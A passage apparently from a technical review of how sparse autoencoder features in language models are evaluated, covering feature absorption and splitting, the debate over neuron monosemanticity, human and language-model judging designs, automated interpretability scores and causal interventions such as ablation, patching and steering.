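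Across 40 combinations of five SAE designs with eight pairings of model and dataset, the rank correlation between stability and monosemanticity was 0.71. Within single models it ranged from 0.37 to 0.93. Because the 40 points come from five designs, differences between the designs may explain much of the correlation. The result supports the theory linking geometry to meaning more than it validates the manual score.

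None of these label-free measures detects poor recall. A feature that fires only on residential leases could score highly on all three, even if its label is "contracts".

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting is one of two faults of SAEs that lower recall without lowering precision. The SAE divides one concept among several features, for example by splitting contracts into leases, employment agreements and software licences. Each feature has low recall for contracts, but together they may cover the concept completely. Splitting may not be a fault if the user wants the finer categories.

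Feature absorption is harder to notice. The dictionary has a general feature for contracts and a specific one for leases, but the general feature doesn't fire on leases because the specific one does. Training for sparsity favors this whenever one concept implies another. Suppose the contract and lease directions are perpendicular, and the vector for a lease contains both with strength 1. Separate features reconstruct it perfectly with two activations and an L1 penalty of 2. If the lease feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the vector perfectly by itself, with a strength and penalty of √2, or about 1.41.

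Interference can also keep the contract feature from activating, as it did on the French lease in the earlier worked example. In that example the reconstruction lacked the contract direction, whereas in absorption the reconstruction contains it as part of another feature's direction.

A feature can miss arbitrary examples of the concept it seems to represent. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a feature for tokens that start with S might fire on 95% of them but miss the rest, including "short", because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed the first-letter information. Someone who checks only the tokens the feature fires on would not find these misses.

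They measure absorption on first letters because the correct answer is always known. The method, adapted from work by Chanin and colleagues, runs as follows:

1. Train an ordinary logistic regression classifier on the model's activations to recognise one letter. Its direction stands in for the model's own representation of that letter.
2. Use sparse probing to find the main feature for the letter. Add further features to the main set for as long as each one raises F1 by more than 0.03. These additions count as splitting.
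3. Collect held-out tokens that the ordinary classifier gets right but the main features miss.
4. On each such token, look for another active feature whose direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the classifier's direction, and which supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along it. If there is one, count the token as a case of absorption.

The test depends mostly on the 40% rule, because about one random direction in nine would pass the similarity threshold by chance in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Chanin and colleagues used ablation in the last step instead, but that fails in later layers, where the model has already copied the letter information to another token.

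For most designs, absorption got worse as dictionaries grew. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, whose nested portions make absorption less likely. ReLU SAEs appeared to have little absorption in an earlier version of the benchmark, but after Karvonen and colleagues improved the training, they had the most. The team thinks the early result came from many dead features, which can't absorb anything. A low absorption score is therefore weak evidence unless the share of live features is also known.

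The test is less certain for concepts such as "contract", because no spelling rule determines which texts count. Checking whether the 280 missed contracts have something in common is still useful. If most of them are leases and a lease feature fires on them, absorption is the likely cause.

### Words with several meanings

A feature that appears to respond to contracts may respond only to the word "contract". Passages that contain the word usually contain the concept too, so the test needs sentences that separate them:

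| Sentence | Word | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant signed a contract. | yes | yes |
| Children rarely contract the disease. | yes | no |
| The landlord shall repair the roof at its own expense. | no | yes |
| Leave the dough to rest for an hour. | no | no |

A feature for the concept should fire on the first and third sentences, and a feature for the word should fire on the first and second. If all their strongest firings came from sentences like the first, those firings could look identical.

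Most language models process text from left to right, so a feature has exactly the same activation at "contract" in "The contract was void" and "The contract killer fled". To test whether the feature distinguishes the two meanings, the researcher has to put the words that settle the meaning before "contract" or record the feature on later tokens.

The test can also cover a whole dictionary. The researcher collects pairs of sentences that share a word, with the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others, and checks which feature is most active at that word in each sentence. It should usually be the same feature when the senses match and a different one when they don't. A failure may not be due to the SAE, since early layers may not have separated the senses yet. If an ordinary classifier trained on the model's activations can't distinguish the senses either, the failure doesn't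 count against the dictionary. Feature splitting also complicates the results, because two features may legitimately cover different parts of one sense.

### Are neurons already clean?

All these tests require someone to decide what counts as one concept. In late 2026, a dispute over neurons showed how much the results depend on that decision. The neurons were the hidden units of a transformer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which process each token separately.

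In an October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the field misread the early evidence for superposition, including some he helped produce. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. For comparison, a 2023 project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

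He explains many apparent mixtures as the result of neurons growing offshoots during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic. He says that the 90% depends on how far down the activation range one looks and on what one regards as a single thing. For instance, the Titanic neuron's weak activations include other sea voyages and steam engines.

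In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. They defined a neuron by its role instead of by the similarity of the texts that activate it. For each neuron's important firings, they traced which earlier components drive the neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes".

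They report three main results:

- Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
- Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. Some were genuinely polysemantic.
- From a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.

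The detection test is easier than it sounds, because random text rarely resembles the texts that activate a neuron. If the 5% error rate applied equally to passages that activate the neuron and passages that don't, and the neuron fired on 900 of 100,000 passages, only about 15% of the predicted firings would be correct. The result on roles is more interesting, but an agent that searches for long enough may find a theme in almost any set of passages. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random directions as baselines. If the method found equally tidy modes in random directions, tidy modes would not be evidence of anything special about neurons.

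A neuron that looks polysemantic from its inputs may still have a consistent effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely, since the tool is called John the Ripper. In the paper's samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% of cases or fewer. This is a weaker claim than monosemanticity, because a neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions.

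### Weak activations and the choice of texts

Goodfire's position conflicts with the advice to sample the whole activation range. Tigges and colleagues argue that neurons have most of their effect above the 97th percentile of activation and below the 3rd, so a description of those extremes covers what matters for the model's computation. This argument is reasonable if the aim is to explain what the model computes, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use a unit as a detector, because weak activations on the wrong inputs still cause false positives.

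Earlier evidence in favour of features may rest on the same difference. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) identified the features and neurons associated with five kinds of fact in Gemma 2 models. They then ran the models on 2,591 facts at a time, varying the share of those kinds from 0% to 100%. The features' average activation rose with the share, while the neurons were already active at 0% and changed little. Goodfire could reply that such background activity barely affects the output. However, Chen and colleagues also found that removing a single top feature lowered the probability of the right answer about three times as much as removing a single neuron. In their comparison of ways to split up the activations in Gemma-2-9B, SAE features scored about 0.64 for interpretability, roughly twice as high as the best alternative among principal components, independent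 components and random directions.

*NeuronScope* (2026) also gets better descriptions by dividing a neuron's activations into modes, but it presents the modes as hidden polysemanticity, which is the opposite way of describing similar observations. Whether a neuron with three modes is "clean" depends partly on vocabulary, but the number of modes and how well a description predicts the neuron's activity do not.

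The claim that weak activations matter so little is also disputed. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (28 November 2026), inneratom-ai repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models, always allowing a 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token grew from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's figure of 7.8% of neurons kept also leaves out an expert that is always active in that model. Including it raises the share to about 18% under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. These results weaken the claim about sparsity but don't test whether a neuron has one meaning, which inneratom-ai plans to examine in a separate labelling study.

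The choice of texts affects every number in this debate. A feature that fires on contracts and knitting patterns has perfect precision for contracts in a corpus of legal documents. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents the company used and proposes harder ones, including nonsense, jailbreak prompts, system prompts and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. The post contains no experiment, but the objection is sound. Safety researchers mostly want to understand models in unusual situations, and a description fitted to ordinary text may fail there.

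Other results give reasons not to dismiss neurons altogether. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many features of transcoders, which are dictionaries that learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, are effectively single neurons. The remaining features vary from one training run to the next, but they represent many interpretable concepts that no single neuron does.

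Even if Goodfire is right about MLP neurons, most of the SAEs discussed so far would still be needed, because they are trained on the residual stream, where the entries of the activation vector are not neurons in this sense. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression similar to superposition to occur in the residual stream but not in the MLPs, partly because interference everywhere would create too much noise. On that view, a researcher could study the MLPs neuron by neuron but would still need a dictionary to separate the concepts in the residual stream.

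## Judgements by people and by language models

The dispute about neurons is partly about what a person would accept as one concept. Researchers can test this directly by showing people the inputs on which a feature fires. Three designs are common:

| Design | What the rater sees | What the rater does | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric rating | Passages on which the feature fires | Scores how clearly they share a theme | Undefined |
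| Forced choice | Inputs that activate the feature strongly and weakly, then two new inputs | Picks the new input that activates the feature | 50% |
| Intruder detection | Four passages that activate the feature and one that doesn't | Picks the odd one out | 20% |

### Rubric ratings

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues used a rubric to rate features and neurons from a small language model. The rater, a member of the team, did not know which were which, so a preference for features could not directly affect the scores.

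Some later studies hide more information from the judges. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had two language models rate the coherence of 75 features from 1 to 5. The models saw the 15 passages that most strongly activated each feature, but not how often it fired or which SAE design it came from. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74. *From Input to Output* (2026) had two researchers rate how plausible the descriptions of 40 features were. Neither knew the other's ratings or the scores from the automated system that the study was validating. One researcher agreed with the system's pass-or-fail verdict on 38 of the 40 features, and the other on 37. The sample included features with low, middle and high scores, so this agreement doesn't just come from a sample of good features.

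Ratings can be hard to interpret even when raters are blinded, because a generous rater might give a 4 to any passages that loosely share a theme, and there is no chance level to compare it with. One remedy is to mix in sets of passages taken from many different features. If those sets also average 4, a 4 is little evidence that a feature is coherent.

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) criticise studies that show raters only a feature's strongest activations. Raters then can't see when the feature fires weakly on inputs that don't fit its label, or fails to fire on inputs that do, as in the contract example. They say such studies measure recall, because they treat the label as a prediction of the feature's activity. If the feature is treated as a detector of what the label describes, the same quantity is precision.

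They instead estimate how well a unit's activation correlates with the presence of the labelled concept across a whole set of images. Paying three people to check every image for a single label would cost about $600. They cut the number of images to check about 30-fold by mostly choosing those likely to affect the correlation, based on the activations and a cheap model's predictions of whether the concept is present.

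Careless raters were also a problem. On the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, about 13% of answers were wrong, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". If 1,000 of 100,000 passages were contracts, a rater with this error rate would correctly mark 870 of them but would also wrongly mark 12,870 other passages.

Several raters help, but a majority vote can still mislead. Suppose two raters say that a passage is a contract and a third disagrees. If their errors are independent, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that it really is one:

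(0.87² × 0.13 × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.13 × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.87 × 0.99) = 6%

If all three say yes, the probability is 75%. Oikarinen and colleagues combined votes this way, so they needed only about a fifth as many ratings.

### Forced choice

In a forced-choice task, the activations determine the correct answer, so a rater's generosity can't raise the score. Borowski and colleagues applied this design to vision models in 2021. Their participants saw the images that activated a unit most and least, then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. In 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues used the task on 720 units from nine models and concluded that more capable models are not necessarily more interpretable.

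Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that the baseline can be higher than the 50% expected from guessing. They repeated the task for two of the nine models, but replaced the most activating images with images from the middle of the activation range, which contain little or no information about the unit. People still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. They could use the least activating images to work out what the unit did not respond to, and so rule out one of the answers.

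In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. ResNet-50 was 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 was about 26 points above its own, so subtracting the baselines reverses their order.

Colin and colleagues avoid the problem by not giving participants a wrong answer to choose. In their study of SAE features from six vision models, participants saw nine strongly activating images with heat maps of where the feature fired. They then either clicked on the part of a new image where they expected it to fire, or described the feature in their own words. The analysis includes the 377 of about 440 recruits who passed the practice trials, answered all four attention checks correctly and took a normal amount of time.

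On the clicking task, where chance is 50, features from a model trained on labelled images scored 86, and features from DINOv2, which learned without labels, scored 71. Yet people who described DINOv2's features were the most confident, at 3.68 out of 5, and their descriptions agreed least with one another. A rater's confidence is therefore weak evidence that they have understood a feature.

The design also works for text and can test a label. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), annotators read a label and two texts with similar meanings, then chose the one they thought activated the feature. With the best method's labels, they averaged 43.67 correct answers out of 50, while guessing would average 25.

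### Intruder detection

Intruder detection doesn't need a label. It began with topic models, where people looked for the word that didn't belong in a list. In July 2025, Paulo and Belrose adapted it to SAE features in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, partly because they doubted that every interpretable feature can be described in a short phrase.

They tested 56 features from four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. Each question showed five passages of 32 tokens. Four activated the feature and came from the same tenth of its activation range. The fifth, the intruder, activated other features but not this one. Highlights marked the tokens on which the feature fired, and the intruder had about the same number of highlights in random places. The features appeared in random order, and the raters didn't know which part of the activation range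 they were seeing.

People found the intruder 65% of the time on average, compared with 20% by chance, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest deciles. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but stayed above chance, so weak activations still carry some meaning.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 answered the same kind of question about the same features. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, although people usually did better. This suggests the model was not relying on patterns too obscure for people to see. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, found only 27% of the intruders, so a low score can result from using a weak model as the judge.

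The human results have two weaknesses. First, the raters were the authors, who knew the method and had more experience with SAE features than most people. Second, the evidence that raters agree comes from two people and 40 features, with only 3 to 5 questions per feature. Their scores had a correlation of 0.87, but with four questions, a score can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and the score for a feature with a true accuracy of 65% has a standard error of 24 points. The raters probably rank features similarly overall, but the data can't show whether they would agree about a given feature.

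Paulo and Belrose also tried a harder version, in which all five passages activated the feature but one came from a different decile. If most features were simply on or off and had one meaning, nobody should be able to find the odd one out. Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time when it was a weak passage among four strong ones, but only about 13% of the time, below chance, when it was a strong passage among weak ones. Strong and weak activations of the same feature therefore often look different, but a feature that measures degree should have produced more symmetrical results.

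The highlights can reveal which passage is the intruder. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) used intruder detection on a model that predicts protein structures. Their passages were stretches of 33 amino acids centred on the feature's strongest activation. When the intruder's highlights were placed at random, a rule that used only the highlights found the intruder 80.4% of the time by choosing the stretch with an unmarked centre. They fixed this by copying the intruder's highlights from a stretch that did activate the feature, and the rule's accuracy fell to 20.4%.

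### How many questions are enough

Suppose a rater answers ten intruder questions about each feature, and a feature passes if the rater finds at least five of the intruders. For a meaningless feature, the rater can only guess. The probability of passing is

P(X ≥ 5) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(10−k), summed over k = 5 to 10, = 0.033

About 33 of 1,000 meaningless features would pass. This matters more when fewer features are meaningful. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 features are meaningful and the rater finds 65% of their intruders. About 91 of these would pass, along with 30 of the 900 meaningless ones, so a quarter of the features that pass would be meaningless. With 20 questions and the same 50% threshold, the probability that a meaningless feature passes by luck falls to 0.0026.

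Jedryszek and Crook also set the threshold at 50%, but they asked 24 to 54 questions per feature. Even with 24 questions, a guesser would pass only about once in 1,000 attempts. Of the 141 features they tested, 17 passed. With a looser test that required only accuracy significantly above chance (p < 0.05), 61 would have passed.

Luck can't explain most of this difference, because only about seven of 141 meaningless features would pass the looser test. The other features probably have some pattern that the judge could partly detect. But with 42 questions, the median in the study, the judge needs to find only 14 intruders for a significant result, and a feature whose intruder the judge misses two times out of three is hardly interpretable in any useful sense.

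### Labels written and scored by language models

Asking people dozens of questions about each of 73,728 features is impractical. Most studies instead use an automated interpretability score, which is how accurately a language model can predict a feature's activity from its label. One model writes the label, and then another, or a fresh copy of the same one, makes the predictions on new passages. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the approach for neurons in 2023. Three versions are common:

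| Method | What the scoring model sees, besides the label | What it predicts | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A passage | The activation on every token | Correlation of 0 |
| Detection | A passage | Whether the feature fires anywhere in it | 50% |
| Fuzzing | A passage with some tokens marked | Whether the feature fires on the marked tokens | 50% |

For simulation, the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Suppose the contract feature's activations on five tokens are 0, 4, 0, 0 and 8, and the model predicts 0, 5, 0, 0 and 5. The correlation is 0.92, because the model predicted activity on the right tokens and only got their relative strengths wrong.

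*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a typical set-up. Llama 3.1 70B wrote each label after seeing 40 activating passages, four from each tenth of the activation range. For detection and fuzzing, the same model then judged 50 new activating passages, also spread over the range, and 50 passages that did not activate the feature. SAE features from Gemma-2-2B averaged 76% for detection, 81% for fuzzing and 0.35 for simulation. The detection and fuzzing averages come from 500 features, but the simulation average comes from only 50 because simulation takes much more compute.

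### Bad labels and vague labels

A low score may result from a bad label rather than a bad feature. Suppose the contract feature fires on all contracts and nothing else, but is labelled "residential leases". The detection test has 50 contracts, of which 15 are residential leases, and 50 passages that don't activate the feature. A model that follows the label accepts the 15 leases and rejects everything else, so it is right on 65 of the 100 passages. With the label "contracts", it would be right on all 100.

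Jedryszek and Crook found real cases of this kind by turning labels into predictions about proteins with known annotations. One feature was labelled "proline at structural boundaries" but fired on 86.5% of all prolines, regardless of position, so "proline" alone would have been the right label. The labels of all 17 features that had passed the intruder test named the right amino acids. Of the 16 labels that also made a testable claim about the amino acids' context, 11 were right about it.

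The steps between a feature and its score can also lose information. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted simulation to images by cutting each image into 16 squares and having a model caption them. The labelling and scoring models read only the captions, so a feature that responds to something the captions leave out gets a low score, even if it responds consistently. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may not reflect a flaw in the feature.

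The opposite error, a good score for a poor label, is harder to notice because a good score gives no reason to investigate. Suppose a feature activates on contracts and knitting patterns, and its label is "text that tells people what to do". The scoring model might accept 48 of 50 activating passages and only 5 of 50 random ones, for an accuracy of 93%. If the 50 negative examples were instead statutes, recipes and assembly manuals, the model might accept 45 of them, and its accuracy would fall to 53%.

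Tests often use random passages as negative examples. The detection test in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares the most strongly activating passages with random ones. The forced-choice task in *SAEExplainer* is stricter because its two texts have similar meanings.

Published labels are likely to contain both kinds of error. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) filtered labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, before using them as training data, because they found that the labels varied widely in reliability. They cite earlier work in which labels were too broad, had the wrong meaning, failed to distinguish a feature from similar ones, or left out the feature's effect on the output.

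### Scoring well without reading the label

A good score is evidence for a label only if the scoring model needed the label to get it. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested whether labels were needed in 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 features of GPT-2 small. The software had marked an average of 1.9 tokens in activating passages and 3.6 in non-activating ones. Within a run, it marked the same number of tokens in every non-activating passage. A rule that was given this number and rejected every passage with that many marks was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage, whereas the language models that had read the labels were right 83.8% of the time.

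The rule had an unfair advantage because it used the number, but a second rule that used only the marks still reached 90.2% on 500 other features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

However, the models may not have relied on the marks. When Chen gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks, the two best rules fell to chance, but Llama 3.1 70B's score barely changed. A preregistered test on 49 features also found no evidence that a related cue, the position of the strongest activation, changed which features ranked highest. The test may have been too weak to detect such an effect, since it also missed a cue that Chen had planted.

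These results give more reason to doubt the absolute value of a score than comparisons between features. Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score that a rule can get without the label. A second control is to shuffle the labels among the features. On passages cut so that the position of the strongest activation gave no clues, a commercial model called Jev had a simulation score of 0.33 with the right labels and 0.01 with shuffled ones. The difference is the part of the score that depends on the label. Shuffling labels won't show whether a dictionary is any better than a random one, which needs a different control.

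### Calibrating the judge

Researchers should first test a language model judge on questions with known answers. Jedryszek and Crook began with 20 features that each clearly detected one type of amino acid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found only 17% of the intruders, no better than guessing. The fault was in their software, which limited the answer to 16 tokens and often failed to read it correctly. With a limit of 512 tokens, accuracy rose to 97%. Without these 20 features, they could easily have concluded that the whole dictionary was uninterpretable. They also included questions in which all five stretches came from different features, and the judge scored 17%, as expected from guessing.

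The known features also need to cover the kind of concept that the study is about. These 20 showed only that the judge could recognise types of amino acid, and it turned out to do little else. A simple rule that compared the highlighted amino acids was right on 36.3% of all the questions, slightly more than the judge's 34.3%. On 150 questions where the intruder had the same main amino acid as the other stretches, the judge did no better than guessing. The equivalent for the contract feature would be an intruder that contains the word "contract" in another sense, which a judge that relies on the word alone would miss.

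Calibration also requires comparison with people, and the apparent agreement depends heavily on the choice of statistic. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators repeated the automated procedure on 30 features, making 450 predictions each. They agreed with GPT-5-mini on 97.3% of the predictions, but the correlation between the human and automated scores was only 0.74. With 15 predictions per feature, one different answer changes a feature's score by almost seven points, which may be enough to change its rank when most scores are close together.

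Raw agreement can also look better than it is. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), three psychologists and a language model judged whether 723 candidate features were valid. The psychologists accepted 138 after discussing their disagreements, the model accepted 286, and 103 were accepted by both. The paper emphasises that the model found 75% of the features the psychologists accepted, but the psychologists rejected 64% of the features the model accepted.

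The two sides gave the same verdict on 505 of the 723 features, or 70%. If they had accepted features at the same rates but at random, they would still have agreed on 56%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.3

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, so this is fairly poor. *From Input to Output* also reports 70% agreement on one of its labelling tasks, but with a kappa of 0.58, because chance agreement was only about 29%.

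In vision, the evidence that automated scores match human ones is still limited. Chiaburu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between a language model's scores and those of survey participants. But the comparison used 14 images and two features, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. The model also predicted both features' activity better than the average participant did, so its score may overstate how well a person would understand the features.

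### Where people are still needed

People are still needed to calibrate a language-model judge on a new kind of feature, even if the model then makes most of the judgements. For specialist subjects, those people need to be specialists. After the comparison above, *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* had a psychologist check every label that the model produced and sent uncertain cases to a panel of three. Good annotations can replace some of this work, as they did for proteins, but only for concepts that the annotators included.

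People are also needed to find out whether a label is useful to them. Intruder detection and the automated scores only concern when a feature fires. Someone who knows that a feature stands for contracts may still be unable to predict what the model will do with a lease. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as how well someone can predict a model's outputs given its explanations. The person may predict the output for a new input, or how the output changes when the researcher edits an input whose output the person has already seen.

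A high score on such a test is not enough, because people can often guess what a model will write from the prompt alone. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that language models used in place of people can also make predictions without using the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a two-phase design to measure how much an explanation adds. It studies models' explanations of their own behaviour, but the same design would suit feature labels. Participants would first predict how the model continues several leases without seeing any labels, then repeat the task on similar leases with the labels of the active features. If their accuracy doesn't improve, the labels haven't helped them, even if those labels have high detection scores.

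## What happens when a feature is changed

A feature can fire on every contract and on nothing else without affecting what the model writes. Later layers multiply the activation vector x by weight matrices. If Wd = 0 for a matrix W and a direction d, then adding d to x at any strength a has no effect on the result, because W(x + ad) = Wx. If this is true of the contract direction in all the later layers, an SAE can still find the direction, but the model doesn't use it. The model may also have used the information in an earlier layer, and the information may simply remain in the residual stream. Or the model may rely on another feature, such as one for formal English, that happens to fire on the same passages.

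*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that the neurons OpenAI labelled in 2023 lacked causal influence on the concepts in their labels.

To find out whether the model uses a feature, the researcher has to change the feature's value and see what happens to the output. Three interventions are common:

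| Intervention | New value of the feature | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Zero, or an average | Whether the output depends on the feature where it fires |
| Activation patching | Its value on another input | Whether the feature accounts for the difference between two inputs |
| Steering | Any value the researcher chooses | What the direction can make the model do |

### Ablation

The researcher runs the model on a lease and encodes the activation vector at the SAE's layer. They set the contract feature's entry in z to zero, decode the result, and run the remaining layers on the decoded vector. They then measure how much the probability of contract words changes.

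The SAE's reconstruction error also changes the output, so the baseline matters. Suppose the model gives "tenant" a probability of 0.25 normally, 0.20 with the SAE in place, and 0.12 once the contract feature is at zero. Only the drop from 0.20 to 0.12 comes from the feature. Alternatively, the researcher can add the error x − x̂ back after the change. If the feature has the value z_j and the direction d_j, the later layers then receive

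x̂ − z_j d_j + (x − x̂) = x − z_j d_j

which is the original vector without the feature's contribution. Karvonen and colleagues add the error back in two of the benchmark tests described below.

Instead of setting a feature to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average value, and resample ablation sets it to its value on a randomly chosen input. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats all three as doses of the same intervention, since they move the value by different amounts. For a rare feature, zero and the mean are nearly the same. If the contract feature fires on 0.9% of passages, with an average strength of 4 when it fires, its mean is 0.036. The choice matters more for a feature that is active most of the time.

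A drop from 0.20 to 0.12 is hard to interpret without controls:

- **Random directions of equal size.** The researcher subtracts a random vector with the same length as z_j d_j. If "tenant" falls just as far, the model is only reacting to damage. This control is lenient, because a random direction mostly points where the model is insensitive, as the work on SAE errors showed. The directions of other features make a harder comparison.
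- **Features matched on firing rate.** Ablating a feature that is active on most tokens usually does more damage than ablating a rare one. The comparison features should fire about as often and as strongly as the contract feature, and they have to be active on the same leases.
- **Unrelated outputs.** The model's grammar and its handling of numbers should stay the same. The researcher has to test this inside leases, where the contract feature is active.

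### Activation patching

Patching uses two inputs, a source and a target. The researcher records the feature's value on the source and inserts it while the model processes the target.

Suppose the model gives "tenant" a probability of 0.20 at some point in a lease and 0.01 at a similar point in a set of wedding vows. The difference in log probability is 3.0. Patching the contract feature's value from the lease into the vows raises the probability to 0.03, an increase of 1.1 in log probability. The contract feature therefore accounts for about 37% of the difference between the two passages. Patching the value from the vows into the lease should lower the probability.

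A suitable control is to patch the feature's value from one lease into another. Both are contracts, so the output should change little. If it changes a lot, the feature represents something besides "contract", or the patching is disturbing the model.

### Steering

Researchers usually steer a feature while the model continues a neutral prompt such as "I think". They then check whether the text becomes more related to the labelled concept and whether it stays coherent.

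The main difficulty is choosing how strongly to change the feature. A weak change may have no visible effect, while a strong one often makes the model repeat a single word. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested features over a range of strengths in a model with 9 billion parameters. It found that 2.7% of the features at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 did not respond at any strength tested. The study had already discarded features that barely changed the output at a reference strength, so the unresponsive features did have some effect. Failure to steer at one strength is weak evidence that a feature does nothing.

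Features also differ in how much they disturb the model at the same steering strength. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore steer the feature under test and two random features until each produces the same KL divergence from the model's normal output. A language model then reads the three resulting sets of texts and picks the one that fits the label, which it would get right 33% of the time by guessing.

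### Causal specificity

An intervention should change its target and little else. Causal specificity puts this into one number:

causal specificity = effect on the target / average absolute effect on everything else

In the ablation example, the log probability of "tenant" fell by 0.51. Suppose the log probabilities of three unrelated groups of words change by +0.02, −0.03 and +0.01. The average absolute change is 0.02, so the specificity is 0.51 / 0.02, or about 26. Without absolute values, the three changes would average to zero. A specificity near 1 means that the target changed about as much as the unrelated words, as would happen if the ablation damaged the model generally.

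The ratio should never appear alone. A fall of 0.0026 with an average side effect of 0.0001 also gives a ratio of 26, but a fall that small makes no practical difference. A ratio of zero can mean either that the feature fired without affecting the target or that it didn't fire. Bal therefore reports each ratio with the fraction of relevant inputs on which the feature fired.

The result also depends on which words count as "everything else". For a contract feature, words from statutes make a harder comparison than sports words.

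### RAVEL

The benchmark in which Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, test interpretability methods applies the same idea to facts. It covers five types of entity, including cities and Nobel laureates, each with several attributes. For the continent of a city, the test works as follows:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the values of the features that supposedly encode the continent.
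2. Run it on "Paris is in the continent of", and insert Tokyo's values at the last token of "Paris". The model should now answer "Asia" instead of "Europe".
3. Make the same change in "People in Paris speak". The model should still answer "French", not "Japanese".

The cause score is the share of continent questions whose answer changes to the one for Tokyo. The isolation score is the share of questions about other attributes that still get the answer for Paris, averaged over those attributes. The disentanglement score is the mean of the two, so a cause score of 70% and an isolation score of 90% give a disentanglement score of 80%.

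Reports should always give the cause and isolation scores alongside the mean, because very different interventions can have similar means. A perfect swap of everything the model knows about the two cities would score 100% on cause and 0% on isolation, for a mean of 50%. An intervention that changes nothing would have about the opposite scores and a similar mean, because the benchmark mostly uses questions that the model answers correctly. On Llama2-7B, SAE features had a mean score of 48.6% for entities not used in training. The best method, which learned directions from examples of both kinds of question, had a mean of 60.1%.

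A low isolation score may also result from how the model stores attributes, since a correct dictionary can't separate two attributes that the model stores together. Huang and colleagues found that all five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude. Language and continent could be separated.

RAVEL usually tests a group of features. Huang and colleagues selected the group with a linear classifier. Karvonen and colleagues' version for SAEs trains a mask on 7,000 examples to select which features to transfer, then computes the score on a separate 3,000. The transfer should change the answer in only half of the training examples. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that includes part of RAVEL, balances its prompts in the same way. A good result shows that the dictionary contains a suitable group, but it doesn't validate any individual feature.

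### Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation

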